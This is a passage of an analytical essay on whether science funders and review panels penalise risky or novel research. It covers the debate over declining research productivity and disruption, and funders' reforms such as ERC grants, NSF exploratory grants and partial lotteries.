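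Franzoni and Veugelers report that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same competition. The average funding rate was 21.4%, so this is a relative reduction of about 7% to 9%.

The effect is small and isn't necessarily a mistake. Panel members may have spotted real problems that the individual reviewers missed. To find out, someone would have to track what happened to the rejected proposals.

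For *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, Oxley (2025) observed 75 panels at five funding organisations over three years and interviewed 82 of their members. Individual panellists tended to focus on a proposal's faults and to prefer sure outcomes, and discussion usually strengthened both tendencies. Scoring instructions that described a top-scoring proposal as one without faults made this worse. So did low success rates, because panellists who could fund very few proposals came to see their job as finding reasons to reject the rest.

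If Oxley is right about success rates, the recent fall in NIH's rate should have made its panels more cautious. But Azoulay and Greenblatt's data end in 2015, and the penalty they measured stayed fairly stable as competition for grants increased. The link between lower success rates and more cautious panels is therefore still unproven for NIH.

Other research also suggests that discussion hurts proposals more than it helps them. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. Wang also cites evidence that negative information from one reviewer carries disproportionate weight in a group.

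Reviewers differ in how they react to risk. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling tested reviewers' tolerance of risk experimentally. According to Wang, 605 experienced reviewers scored made-up review statements, and their scores varied more when the statements described higher risk. A funder that wants consistently high scores will therefore tend to reject risky projects, even if some reviewers love them. Novelty seems to divide reviewers less, since a study of 49 journals found that they disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones.

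Scientists may not want funders to work this way. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, gave biomedical researchers hypothetical funding choices and found that the researchers valued disagreement among a proposal's reviewers. Following their preferences would change about 10% of decisions near the funding line. But people may be braver in a survey than when they have to defend a decision to colleagues. It is also unclear whether disagreement indicates a better project. In Wang's own data on papers that a computer science conference had rejected, having one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did not clearly predict later citations after accounting for the average score.

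### How a single score hides a long shot

Funders can disadvantage risky projects even if every reviewer judges them fairly. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a problem with forms that ask reviewers to score a project's impact as one number, which has to combine how valuable success would be with how likely it is.

Suppose one project has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 100, and another has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 6.25. Their expected values are

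0.05 × 100 = 5 and 0.80 × 6.25 = 5

A careful reviewer gives both projects a score of 5. The reviewer has noticed that only the first could be a breakthrough, but the form has no place to record this, so a funder looking for breakthroughs cannot tell the two apart from their scores.

The long shot does worse still if the rating scale has a low ceiling, even when no reviewer is biased against risk. Suppose reviewers rate the value of a success from 1 to 10 and then multiply by its probability. A breakthrough worth 100 can get only 10, so with a 5% chance of success its final score is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The safe project still scores 5, although the two projects have the same expected value.

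Asking for separate scores helps only if reviewers or funders combine them sensibly. *Funding risky research* (Franzoni, 2023) analyses 2,105 reviews of 586 proposals to SSF, a Swedish funder. Reviewers scored technical quality, relevance to society and the applicant's qualifications, and gave an overall score. In the overall score, technical quality had a weight of 0.60, relevance 0.27 and qualifications 0.15.

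With those weights, a proposal that scores 3 for technical quality and 5 for relevance gets 0.60 × 3 + 0.27 × 5 = 3.15 from the two criteria. A proposal with the scores reversed gets 3.81. An important project with an uncertain method therefore scores lower than a less important one with a solid method. In its training slides, NIH tells reviewers to let a project's importance limit its overall score, but the Swedish result suggests that reviewers may not naturally judge proposals that way.

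### The case for caution

Reviewers who prefer safe projects could still be right. Franzoni and Veugelers cite research on chemistry by Jacob Foster and colleagues (2015), who found that papers exploring new chemical relationships were more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail. The extra reward was too small to make up for the failures, so a scientist could expect to do better with safer work. Plenty of risky projects would also achieve little even if they succeeded. Funders should accept risk only when the possible result is worth it, and some projects, such as the Human Genome Project, are both very valuable and very likely to succeed.

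*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Ryan Hill and colleagues, 2025) found that the impact of scientists' new work falls steeply as they move further from their previous work, and that this penalty seems to have grown over time. An NIH panel that expects less from someone who has just changed direction is therefore right on average, which is a good reason to be careful with the pivoting result in Azoulay and Greenblatt's study. But outsiders who entered a subfield after a star scientist's death published an unusual number of highly cited papers, so some moves do lead to influential work.

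Azoulay and Greenblatt also point out that if scientists overrate their own ideas, a funder that holds them back could be serving the public well.

Public funders also have to show results to the politicians who pay for them, which is a stronger reason for caution in a small programme than in a large one. If a programme funds 20 projects that each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 such projects, it falls to 0.6%. NIH makes thousands of R01-equivalent awards a year, so it could fund hundreds of long shots and be almost certain of some successes to report. A large funder can therefore bear the risk much better than a scientist with one or two grants, but project grants leave much of it with the scientist.

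Funders often add that they can't support bold proposals if nobody submits them. In *Risky Business*, an article from the physics funder FQxI, the biologist Carl Bergstrom says that researchers and agencies blame each other. He and Kevin Gross think both are partly right. In a survey cited by Azoulay and Greenblatt, 78% of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private programme, said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. That suggests many bold ideas never reach a panel, though scientists answering a hypothetical question may overstate how ambitious they would be.

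Caution may also spread through training. Franzoni and Veugelers describe research by Sotaro Shibayama and colleagues, who found that PhD students pick up their supervisors' attitudes to risk and keep them for ten years after training. Students who worked on grant-funded projects were less likely to take risks. If caution does spread this way, changing how panels behave would not immediately produce many bold proposals.

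### Is the penalty larger than caution would justify?

Azoulay and Greenblatt tested this in two ways. The first borrows an idea from the economics of discrimination. If a panel sets a higher bar for risky projects, the risky projects it funds should turn out better than the safe ones. They counted how often patents cited papers from grants that NIH had renewed. On all four measures, the riskier grants led to more patent citations. For extreme outcomes, however, the result reversed once they adjusted for how productive the first grant had been.

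This is suggestive, but the test has a well-known weakness, because funded risky projects can do better on average even when reviewers hold all projects to the same bar. Suppose a panel funds any project worth at least 5. The safe projects that pass are worth between 5 and 7, with an average of 6. The risky ones vary more, so those that pass are worth between 5 and 15, with an average of 10. A proper test would compare projects that only just won renewal, and the study doesn't do this.

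Azoulay and Greenblatt also tested where the penalty is largest. They argue that funders should be most tolerant when they know least about a project's potential value, as with new investigators and very novel research, because they learn the most from trying such projects. Instead, the penalty was sharper for new investigators and, on some measures, for more novel work. In the revised abstract, they say only that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for novel research. In the February 2025 version, the penalties for pivoting and standing out grew with novelty, but those for extreme outcomes and disruption did not detectably grow.

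The result for new investigators has another possible explanation. A panel that knows little about someone has to rely more on the results of their first grant, so one poor paper will hurt them more than it would hurt a famous scientist. Relying on those results could be sensible in each decision and still be harmful overall, if it leads early-career scientists to avoid risk.

Two other findings are consistent with the patent test. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (2019) covers hundreds of thousands of NSF and NIH grants and reports that more novel grants led to more highly cited papers, even after adjusting for the size of the award and the scientist's experience. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a study of a British funder that was less likely to support interdisciplinary teams, although the ones it did support tended to be more successful. Both findings could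 mean that panels hold unusual work to too high a standard, but they have the same weakness as the patent test.

The more persuasive argument, in my view of the evidence's logic, concerns how little panels' scores predict.

If review scores are accurate, funding more risky proposals means giving up better safe ones, so it matters how well scores predict results. Wang describes a study of 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. The panel's ranking would place a grant that produced a paper in the top 10% by citations above one that didn't 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other research has found a moderate link between scores and citations. All these studies are limited because they cover only funded projects, which had already scored well.

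Comparing grants funded during a temporary budget increase partly avoids that flaw. After the 2009 economic stimulus, the same institute funded 165 R01s that it would normally have rejected, along with 458 that scored well enough to be funded anyway. The two groups had a similar citation impact per million dollars, though the extra grants were smaller and shorter, which may have made them look better per dollar. But if projects just below the funding line are about as good as those just above it, NIH could swap some safe projects near the line for riskier ones without losing much.

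NIH could also justify cautious R01 panels by funding bold work elsewhere. Its programmes for such work, including the Pioneer Award, made 106 awards in 2021, and Azoulay and Greenblatt put their funding at 1.8% of the money for R01-equivalent grants. NIH makes many more R21s, which are exploratory grants, but Stephan and Franzoni (2023) argue that these are too small and short to encourage much risk. Scientists often use R21s to prepare an R01 application, so they need results they can publish quickly.

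## 2020 to 2026: is research yielding less, and are institutions the reason?

Grant panels that penalise risk may make science less productive than it could be, even if it is no less productive than it used to be. Blaming institutions for a slowdown requires evidence that researchers achieve less than they once did, and that institutions changed in a way that explains the drop. Economists have good evidence that progress per researcher has fallen, at least on one definition of progress, but the evidence about the cause is much weaker.

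### Progress per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

growth rate of a technology / number of researchers

Their best example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this growth of about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but they came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the early research effort counts as 1, research productivity (growth divided by effort) fell from 35 to 35 / 18 ≈ 1.9, a drop of about 6.8% a year.

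In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that it had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Productivity here is the growth rate divided by research effort, and most of the fall comes from the increase in effort, which rose 23-fold while the growth rate fell by less than half. This estimate is rough because their measure of effort includes spending on music, books and films.

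These results depend on treating a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas, a choice the OECD describes as central to the dispute about the paper. Suppose the same team of plant breeders adds 2 bushels an acre every year. That is 2% growth when the yield is 100 bushels, but only 1% when it is 200. On this definition, the team's research productivity has halved, although it adds as many bushels each year as before.

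Chip research yields less per researcher when output is measured by the growth rate, but more when it is measured by the number of transistors added. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies the number of transistors by about a million. With 18 times as many researchers, each one would be adding over 50,000 times as many transistors as their predecessors did. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

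Percentages are still the better measure for living standards, because an extra thousand transistors mattered a lot on an early chip but make no difference to a modern one. But the formula doesn't count breakthroughs, so it can't show whether they have become rarer.

It also provides no direct evidence about causes, but its examples offer some clues. Companies did most of the research behind Moore's Law, so NIH's review panels can't explain the decline in research productivity there. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the firms in the working paper's sample. Companies can be short-sighted in their own ways, but seeds, chips and medicine are funded very differently, so a shared cause such as harder problems seems more likely than the rules of any one funder.

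### The dispute over disruption

The best-known evidence of a slowdown in academic science comes from the disruption index, which gives a paper a high score if later authors cite it without also citing its references. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) found that the average score five years after publication fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, so they became a smaller share of a growing literature.

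Park and colleagues also found that the titles of later papers contained fewer new pairs of words. This is less independent evidence than it seems, because the stock of earlier titles grows every year, which makes an unused pair harder to find even if scientists are as original as ever.

On August 12, 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, who argue that much of the decline comes from missing references. A paper with no recorded references needs only one citation to get the maximum score of 1. According to Holst, the original analysis included around 970,000 papers with that score, most with no recorded references (The Economist, *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*). The critics checked a sample of 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have references.

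A few such errors can produce a large trend. Suppose that 10% of old papers wrongly score 1 and the rest average 0.02. The overall average is

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118

If better record-keeping cuts the errors to 1%, the average drops by three-quarters, to about 0.03, without any change in the research.

The critics' university, VUB, says correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. The critique's title makes the more cautious claim that faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, says the correction doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

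Park, Leahey and Funk replied in the same issue. In a preprint of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, they point out that the 100 papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, while their main data came from Web of Science. Of the 48 papers in both, Web of Science had the references for 45. They also found that about a fifth of the SciSciNet sample wasn't research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and 24 Curious George picture books. The critics say they also reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that their objection still holds. Funk says the critics did the reconstruction improperly.

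In their reply, Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical model to the original data, and the average score still fell, by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. INSEAD, Park's business school, calls this a large decline, equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. But it is only about a fifth of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original study. Missing references may not account for all of the difference, because the model also adjusts for changes in citation habits. Still, the two sides are closer than their public statements suggest.

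Even the smaller decline may partly reflect longer reference lists and a growing number of papers. The Economist reports that when Alexander Petersen and colleagues corrected for this citation inflation, disruption seemed to rise slightly between 2005 and 2015. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) disputes this objection, but its calculation relies on approximations.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 other studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five authors, and many of the studies apply similar indices to the same few databases, so they are far from 105 independent tests. The studies that don't use citations are more interesting. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found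 that car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints had also become less disruptive.

The phone study found that each company's first products were its most disruptive, as expected, since early products have few predecessors to resemble. This suggests that a field starts with large changes and moves on to refinements, which could happen under any funding system. Disruption rose in fetal surgery and in AI research after 2014, and these exceptions fit the same pattern.

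Park and colleagues argue that exhaustion of the easy problems can't explain the decline, because fields would have run out at different times, and the decline looks similar in all of them. But a fault in the records would also produce a similar decline across fields, and so would a general rise in the amount people have to learn.

### Crowded fields

One institutional explanation is the sheer volume of papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that when thousands of papers appear in a field every year, nobody can read them properly. Researchers fall back on well-known work that their colleagues will recognise, and a promising new idea can't hold attention long enough to build a following. Universities and funders make this worse by rewarding people for publishing more papers.

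Chu and Evans found that citations become more concentrated as fields grow. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%. The most cited papers in large fields also tended to stay the same from year to year.

If this is right, hiring more scientists in a crowded field could slow it down, whereas we would expect hiring to speed it up if the field were short of able people. But fields usually grow as they age, and Chu and Evans concede in their supplementary information that they can't rule out the passage of time as the real cause. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one, and then attract more people because it works. In that case, the stable list of famous papers is a sign of success. We also can't tell from citation counts whether authors ignored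 a better idea or there wasn't one.

### Ageing scientists

Another explanation is that scientists now stay in their posts longer and keep to the ideas they learned when young. Haochuan Cui and colleagues argued this in *Science* in 2026, using records of 12.5 million scholars. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that they found older scientists were better at combining ideas that nobody had linked before, but less likely to displace established ones. The average age of the papers a scientist cited also rose by about one month for every year of their career.

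That last effect is small. If the average scientist in a field were five years further into their career, the field's references would be about five months older. An earlier draft, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* by Cui, Wu and Evans, put the average age of references at eight to twelve years, depending on the scientist's career stage. Steimer reports that ageing affects whole teams and fields more than proportionally, so the five-month estimate may be too low, but probably not by enough to imply a major slowdown.

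The draft also reports that new topics appeared more slowly in fields with more older scientists, and that ageing usually came before the slowdown. That order counts against the idea that young people were simply avoiding stagnant fields. It doesn't prove that ageing caused the slowdown, because a maturing field could age first and slow down later for reasons unrelated to its scientists' ages, and Cui and colleagues say they can't identify the mechanism.

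Evans told Steimer that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas. The draft's evidence for this is that older scientists more often cite younger scientists' papers critically. But Cui and colleagues counted every citation that contrasts or compares two pieces of work as criticism, and papers routinely compare their results with those of other work.

The closest thing to an experiment was the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994. Cui and colleagues found that American scientists then began citing older work than British scientists. Larrègue and Gingras replied that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and was about 0.3 years. They also extended the data and found that references had been getting older in both countries for decades. Cui and colleagues didn't measure how many professors stayed on, so their study is weak evidence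 for bringing back mandatory retirement.

In The Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa suggests that older scientists may also be more conventional as a group because disruptive ones leave academia early. If so, the problem is who keeps a job rather than ageing.

Some scientists do keep changing direction. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured this by the formula

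number of fields ∝ (number of papers)^β

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers increased the number of fields he had worked in by about 65%. For a physicist with a β of 0.23, the increase was about 17%. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, those in the top quarter for β were about as disruptive late in their careers as those in the bottom quarter were at the start. This result makes decline with age look less inevitable, though it again relies on the disputed index, and people who move between fields may differ in many other ways.

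### More to learn and harder problems

Scientists with a high β have become rarer in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. They publish fewer papers, so a system that rewards output would tend to drive them out. But they would also become rarer if fields took longer to master, since learning several would then take most of a career.

Benjamin Jones (2009) sets out this second explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. A newcomer can either study for longer, or learn a narrower area and work with people who know the rest. Both responses reduce what one person can achieve. Jones tested the idea on inventors and found that their age at first patent and their team size had both risen. Inventors in areas with more to learn were also more specialised and worked in larger teams.

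Biomedical scientists have been getting their first R01s later, but inventors also started later, and many of them work for companies and never apply to a grant review panel. Review panels are therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the delay in academia. They may still have added to it, and companies could have raised their hiring requirements for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work.

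Problems can also get harder even for someone who already knows everything relevant. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors fell so quickly because the industry rapidly expanded its research and used up the easier improvements sooner. Their figures for the whole economy also show a steep fall, even though they include growth from new kinds of products, so new fields do not appear to have made up for the decline.

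Neither explanation is easy to prove. People often infer that problems are harder because progress is slower, which would make the explanation true by definition. Jones's predictions about training, specialisation and teams are more useful because they could have proved wrong. But we can't use them to work out how much of the fall in research productivity the burden of knowledge explains.

### What happens when money or people arrive

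If research is limited mainly by the number of able people, extra money should achieve little and extra people should achieve a lot. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled NIH's budget from under $14 billion to about $27 billion. Universities built laboratories and took on more students and postdocs, and grant applications nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006. The share of applications funded stayed near 30% while the budget grew, then fell to about 20% by 2006, after the growth stopped. The biophysicist Frederick Sachs found no matching rise in American biomedical publications (*Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, 2007).

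That is what we would expect if there were too few good scientists to use the money. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, had already found that a large share of extra government research spending went into higher pay, because the supply of researchers responds slowly. But NIH kept its project grants and review panels throughout the doubling, so we would also expect a disappointing result if institutions were the problem. The doubling is good evidence that money alone wasn't the constraint, but it doesn't show whether people or rules were. It does show that trained applicants weren't scarce for long, so any lasting shortage must have been of exceptional people.

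Migration is a better test, since it can suddenly change the number of able scientists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians moved abroad, and many settled in the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that American mathematicians in the same specialities then published less, and that more moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but there was no evidence that it greatly increased total output.

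Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, found a more positive effect from the arrival of chemists who fled Nazi Germany. American inventors' patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' research fields, mainly because new people entered those fields.

The difference may be due to the limited number of posts in mathematics departments, where a brilliant newcomer often took a job that somebody else would have had. Chemical patents have no such limit. The same increase in talent can therefore produce a lot of extra research or very little, depending on whether institutions can make room for it. Expertise also matters, because the chemists brought knowledge that American industry lacked, whereas the mathematicians who competed with Americans worked on similar topics.

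Departures are no easier to interpret. German departments suffered after the Nazi dismissals, for example, but the same government also changed how universities hired and what they taught.

Studies of exceptional individuals show that talent matters and that much of it goes unused. *Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, 2020) followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the top score is 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers later and 4.5% more citations. However, competitors from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers than competitors with the same scores from rich countries.

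The scores date from before anyone had a grant or a university post, so those institutions can't have produced them. But a high score may help someone get into a better university, which could explain part of the later difference. The gap between countries means the supply of researchers depends on schools, money and visas as well as on how many gifted people are born. A country's institutions could therefore leave it short of exceptional scientists even if its grant panels were perfect.

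### How much could funding rules and dominant scientists explain?

Bad institutions can explain a decline only if they got worse or became more harmful as science changed. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data on NIH renewals, the penalty for risky research stayed fairly stable from 1980 to 2015. A stable penalty could have held science back throughout the period without causing a slowdown. Nobody has shown that star scientists deter outsiders more now than they did in the 1970s.

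Other conditions did get worse. Franzoni and Veugelers cite research showing that scholars produce more novel work after they get tenure, and tenure has become rarer. Competition for grants has also become much harsher. These changes are plausible causes of some of the slowdown, but nobody has measured their total effect.

The known effects give a rough idea of how much research productivity better institutions could recover. HHMI appointment raised investigators' output of top 1% papers by an estimated 97%. Research productivity in the US economy fell by about 5.1% a year for more than 70 years. If the same terms raised everyone's important output by 97%, which is a very generous assumption, the gain would cancel about 13 years of that decline. The 95% interval for the HHMI estimate, 23% to 215%, gives a range of about 4 to 22 years.

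The evidence from star scientists' deaths suggests a smaller effect. After a star died, the number of top 1% papers by outsiders rose by about 38%, which would make up for around 6 years of declining research productivity. The subfield's total output rose by 5%, which would make up for one year.

Highly cited papers differ from economic growth, so these sums show only the scale of the effects. They probably overstate the role of institutions, because HHMI chose exceptional people and gave them more money, and the outsiders who entered a star scientist's subfield after the star died gave up work elsewhere. But the studies followed scientists and subfields for a limited time, and would miss a bold project that opened a new field decades later. If those are the projects that have been lost, the true loss could be much larger.

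Without evidence of that, funding rules and dominant scientists seem to account for a modest part of the slowdown. Changing them could still be worthwhile, because even a 20% rise in important research would be valuable whatever caused the slowdown.

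## 2020 to 2026: what happened when funders changed their rules

If funding rules make scientists cautious, changing the rules should lead to bolder research. Several funders have created programmes meant for risky work, and others have changed how they choose whom to fund. Researchers now know a fair amount about who gets funded under these reforms, but much less about whether the science improved.

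### The European Research Council asks for risk

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. Its grants last five years and are worth up to €2.5 million, and holders choose their own topic and team. From 2007 to 2013 the ERC received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400.

*Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) examined whether the European Research Council chose people with a record of highly novel work. Their 2022 working paper, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, gives the details and covers 8,717 applications. Applicants counted as novel if, in the previous five years, they had published a paper among the most novel 1% in its field. A paper's novelty depended on whether its references paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together,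 and on how far apart those journals were. About one applicant in seven counted as novel.

In the raw figures, applicants with novel papers did about as well as everyone else. But they were also more likely to have a paper in the top 1% by citations, which ERC panels strongly favored. Once the researchers adjusted for this and for differences such as field, country and number of papers, applicants with novel papers were less likely to win. The table converts the estimates into chances of winning for otherwise similar applicants, assuming a 10% chance for someone with neither a novel paper nor a top 1% paper.

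| Papers in the previous five years | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |
| Both | 15% |

Novelty therefore cost applicants a quarter of their chances or slightly more, even if they had an excellent citation record.

Veugelers and colleagues report that the penalty was larger for early-career applicants and for those outside top institutions. The gap between early-career and established applicants could easily be due to chance, judging by the working paper's margins of error. If the pattern is real, panels accept unusual work more readily from people and institutions they already trust, which would help incumbents.

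One possible cause is workload. In the first round, each panel sorted 100 to 200 applications using a short proposal and a CV. *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back "high risk"*, in Science|Business, reports the researchers' claim that overwhelmed panels googled applicants' citation figures. That would hurt novel work, which takes longer to collect citations. However, the penalty was almost as large in the second round, when panels had the full proposal and outside experts' reviews, so hurried screening can't be the whole explanation. The ERC reminded panel members of its mission but left the decisions to them, and one member warned applicants, "do not forget the feasibility aspects."

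The researchers couldn't see the proposals, which is an important gap in the study. An applicant whose past work was novel may have proposed something ordinary, or something novel and bad. The penalty also shrank when the researchers defined novelty more loosely, as the top 5% of papers. The ERC's current mission statement no longer emphasises risk and refers more generally to excellence.

### What the ERC's money changed

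The researchers also used difference-in-differences to test whether winners' work became more novel. They found no effect for established scientists. Early-career winners became more likely to publish highly novel papers relative to finalists who lost, but much of the difference came from changes in the losers' work.

On the study's statistical scale, the gap in novelty between early-career winners and losing finalists grew by 0.283. The winners rose by 0.114 and the losers fell by 0.169, so the losers' decline accounts for about 60% of the change. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that rejected scientists who planned to apply again may have concluded from their rejection that novelty didn't help them win grants. About 37% of unsuccessful applicants for starting grants reapplied, and 43% of those won.

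About half of finalists win, so if novelty falls more among losers than it rises among winners, finalists as a group may end up doing slightly less novel work than before. But a general decline in novelty as careers progress would produce the same pattern, and the drop among losers is only marginally distinguishable from chance.

The comparison may also exaggerate how far unsuccessful applicants retreated from novel work. The researchers dropped 340 failed applications from people who won an ERC grant within the next five years, because ERC money would have supported their later work. That was reasonable, but it left a comparison group with a larger share of people who kept losing. The effect disappeared under the looser definition of novelty and under another measure of unusual references. It was clear in the physical sciences and engineering, but not in the life sciences.

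ERC grants had no detectable effect on whether a scientist published a paper in the top 1% by citations. This seems to conflict with the HHMI study, in which appointment roughly doubled the number of such papers. But the ERC study measured only whether a scientist had published at least one such paper, and it followed scientists for just five years. The HHMI investigators took four or five years to pull ahead. HHMI terms are also renewable, so its investigators have more time to recover from a failed idea.

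### Teams in Switzerland and short outlines in Austria

The Swiss National Science Foundation's SINERGIA programme also aimed to fund breakthroughs, but through teams of established scientists. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) studied its 255 applications from 2008 to 2012, of which 114 won funding. They counted a scientist as novel if a recent paper by that scientist cited a new pairing of journals and at least 20 later papers reused that pairing within five years.

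Teams led by a novel scientist were about 19 percentage points less likely to win, and the gap reached about 31 points only after the researchers adjusted for many characteristics. These teams' adjusted scores were 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale. The published percentages imply that only about 35 teams had a novel leader and about 10 of those won. At the other teams' success rate, 16 or 17 would have won, so the finding rests on a difference of six or seven grants.

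Teams with a few novel members did no worse than teams with none. The clearest penalty was for teams with more than two-thirds novel members. This resembles the Harvard experiment, in which reviewers liked some novelty but disliked large amounts of it.

The requirement for later reuse makes the SINERGIA penalty harder to defend as good judgement. The panels were turning down people whose unusual combinations other scientists later adopted, although the panels couldn't have known that at the time.

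Scientists with a record of novel work were about 15% more likely to apply than comparable Swiss scientists. This is some evidence against the complaint that funders receive too few bold applications, but these scientists can still submit safe proposals.

Reviewers may focus more on novelty when funders ask about it separately. In Austria's Emerging Fields programme, a jury first judges three-page outlines, mainly on originality. Outside reviewers then assess full proposals for scientific quality. *Inside the Funding Process* (Kolarz and Machado, 2025) used the language model GPT-4 to analyse 140 reviews from the first competition, which had 45 applications and five winners. Reviewers wrote relatively more about novelty in the first stage and about quality in the second, as the programme intended. The amount of text is a rough guide to what decided the outcome, and it can't show whether the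 five winners were bolder than a normal panel's choices.

### Grants without a review panel

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) went further and funded some projects without outside review. Under its Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER), which ran from 1990 to 2006, a programme officer could approve up to $200,000 for up to two years based on a proposal of a few pages. Officers usually discussed the idea with the scientist first, which helps explain why 76% of proposals were funded in 2005. NSF made 4,972 awards worth $284 million, an average of less than $60,000 each.

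In *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results. One grant supported early work on reading DNA with a tiny pore, before any refereed paper had proposed sequencing DNA this way. The project led to a highly cited paper and an active research community.

It is harder to say how much better SGER was than ordinary review, because the evaluators had no control group and relied partly on grant holders' descriptions of their own results. Many of the discoveries also needed more money later. Two-thirds of the surveyed scientists had used or planned to use their results in a regular proposal, and 73% of those who had already applied had won funding. SGER may have been most useful for getting the preliminary data that review panels want.

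The evaluators treat the 10% figure both as a success and as a sign that officers were cautious. They argue that a truly risky programme should have only a few transformative results, so officers must have chosen projects that were likely to work. But a high success rate could also mean that officers were good at spotting neglected ideas. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how the rejected ideas would have done.

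The spending figures are clearer evidence of caution. NSF allowed officers to spend up to 5% of their funds on SGER, but a 2001 review found that they used about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suggest that NSF may not have rewarded staff for taking risks.

NSF replaced SGER with two similar schemes, EAGER for exploratory work and RAPID for urgent work, and its director again urged officers to spend up to 5% on them. David of the Experiment Foundation, which makes small grants itself, reports in *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* that the two together stayed below 3% even in 2020, when the pandemic increased demand. NSF has no specific budget target for transformative research, according to its *Funding Information* page. People who decide without a panel evidently remain cautious if they have little to gain from a success and could be blamed for a failure.

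NIH has kept its boldest programmes small. It runs four, including the Pioneer Award, that don't require preliminary data, but Franzoni and Veugelers report that NIH recently put one on hold. They estimate that the programmes receive about 0.15% of NIH's external budget and fund roughly 5% of applications. That budget share is hard to reconcile with Azoulay and Greenblatt's estimate of 1.8% of the money for R01-equivalent grants, which would be 0.6% of the external budget even if those grants made up only a third of it. On either estimate, the programmes are far too small to change what most biomedical scientists propose. A 5% success rate may also encourage the fault-finding that Oxley observed in panels with little money to give.

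### Drawing lots

A partial lottery combines peer review with random selection. In the most common version, reviewers set a minimum standard and the funder draws winners from all the proposals that meet it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the ERC, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that have adopted this approach, and points out a flaw. If 40 proposals pass and there is money for 20, the best proposal has only a 50% chance of being funded and can lose to one that every reviewer thought was worse.

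The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids much of this problem by using a lottery only for close calls. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes a statistical model that estimates each proposal's rank and how uncertain that rank is. Proposals that the model can't clearly separate at the funding line go into a draw. In one case from a 2020 fellowship competition, the top five proposals would be funded outright and the draw would choose two of the next four.

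Lotteries spare reviewers from ranking proposals they can't tell apart, but don't specifically favour bold work. If reviewers have already given novel proposals low scores, few will reach the draw. Lotteries should help more where the bias appears later, as at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where panel meetings put novel proposals at a disadvantage. Removing that disadvantage entirely would help 15 to 20 more of every 1,000 novel proposals get funded.

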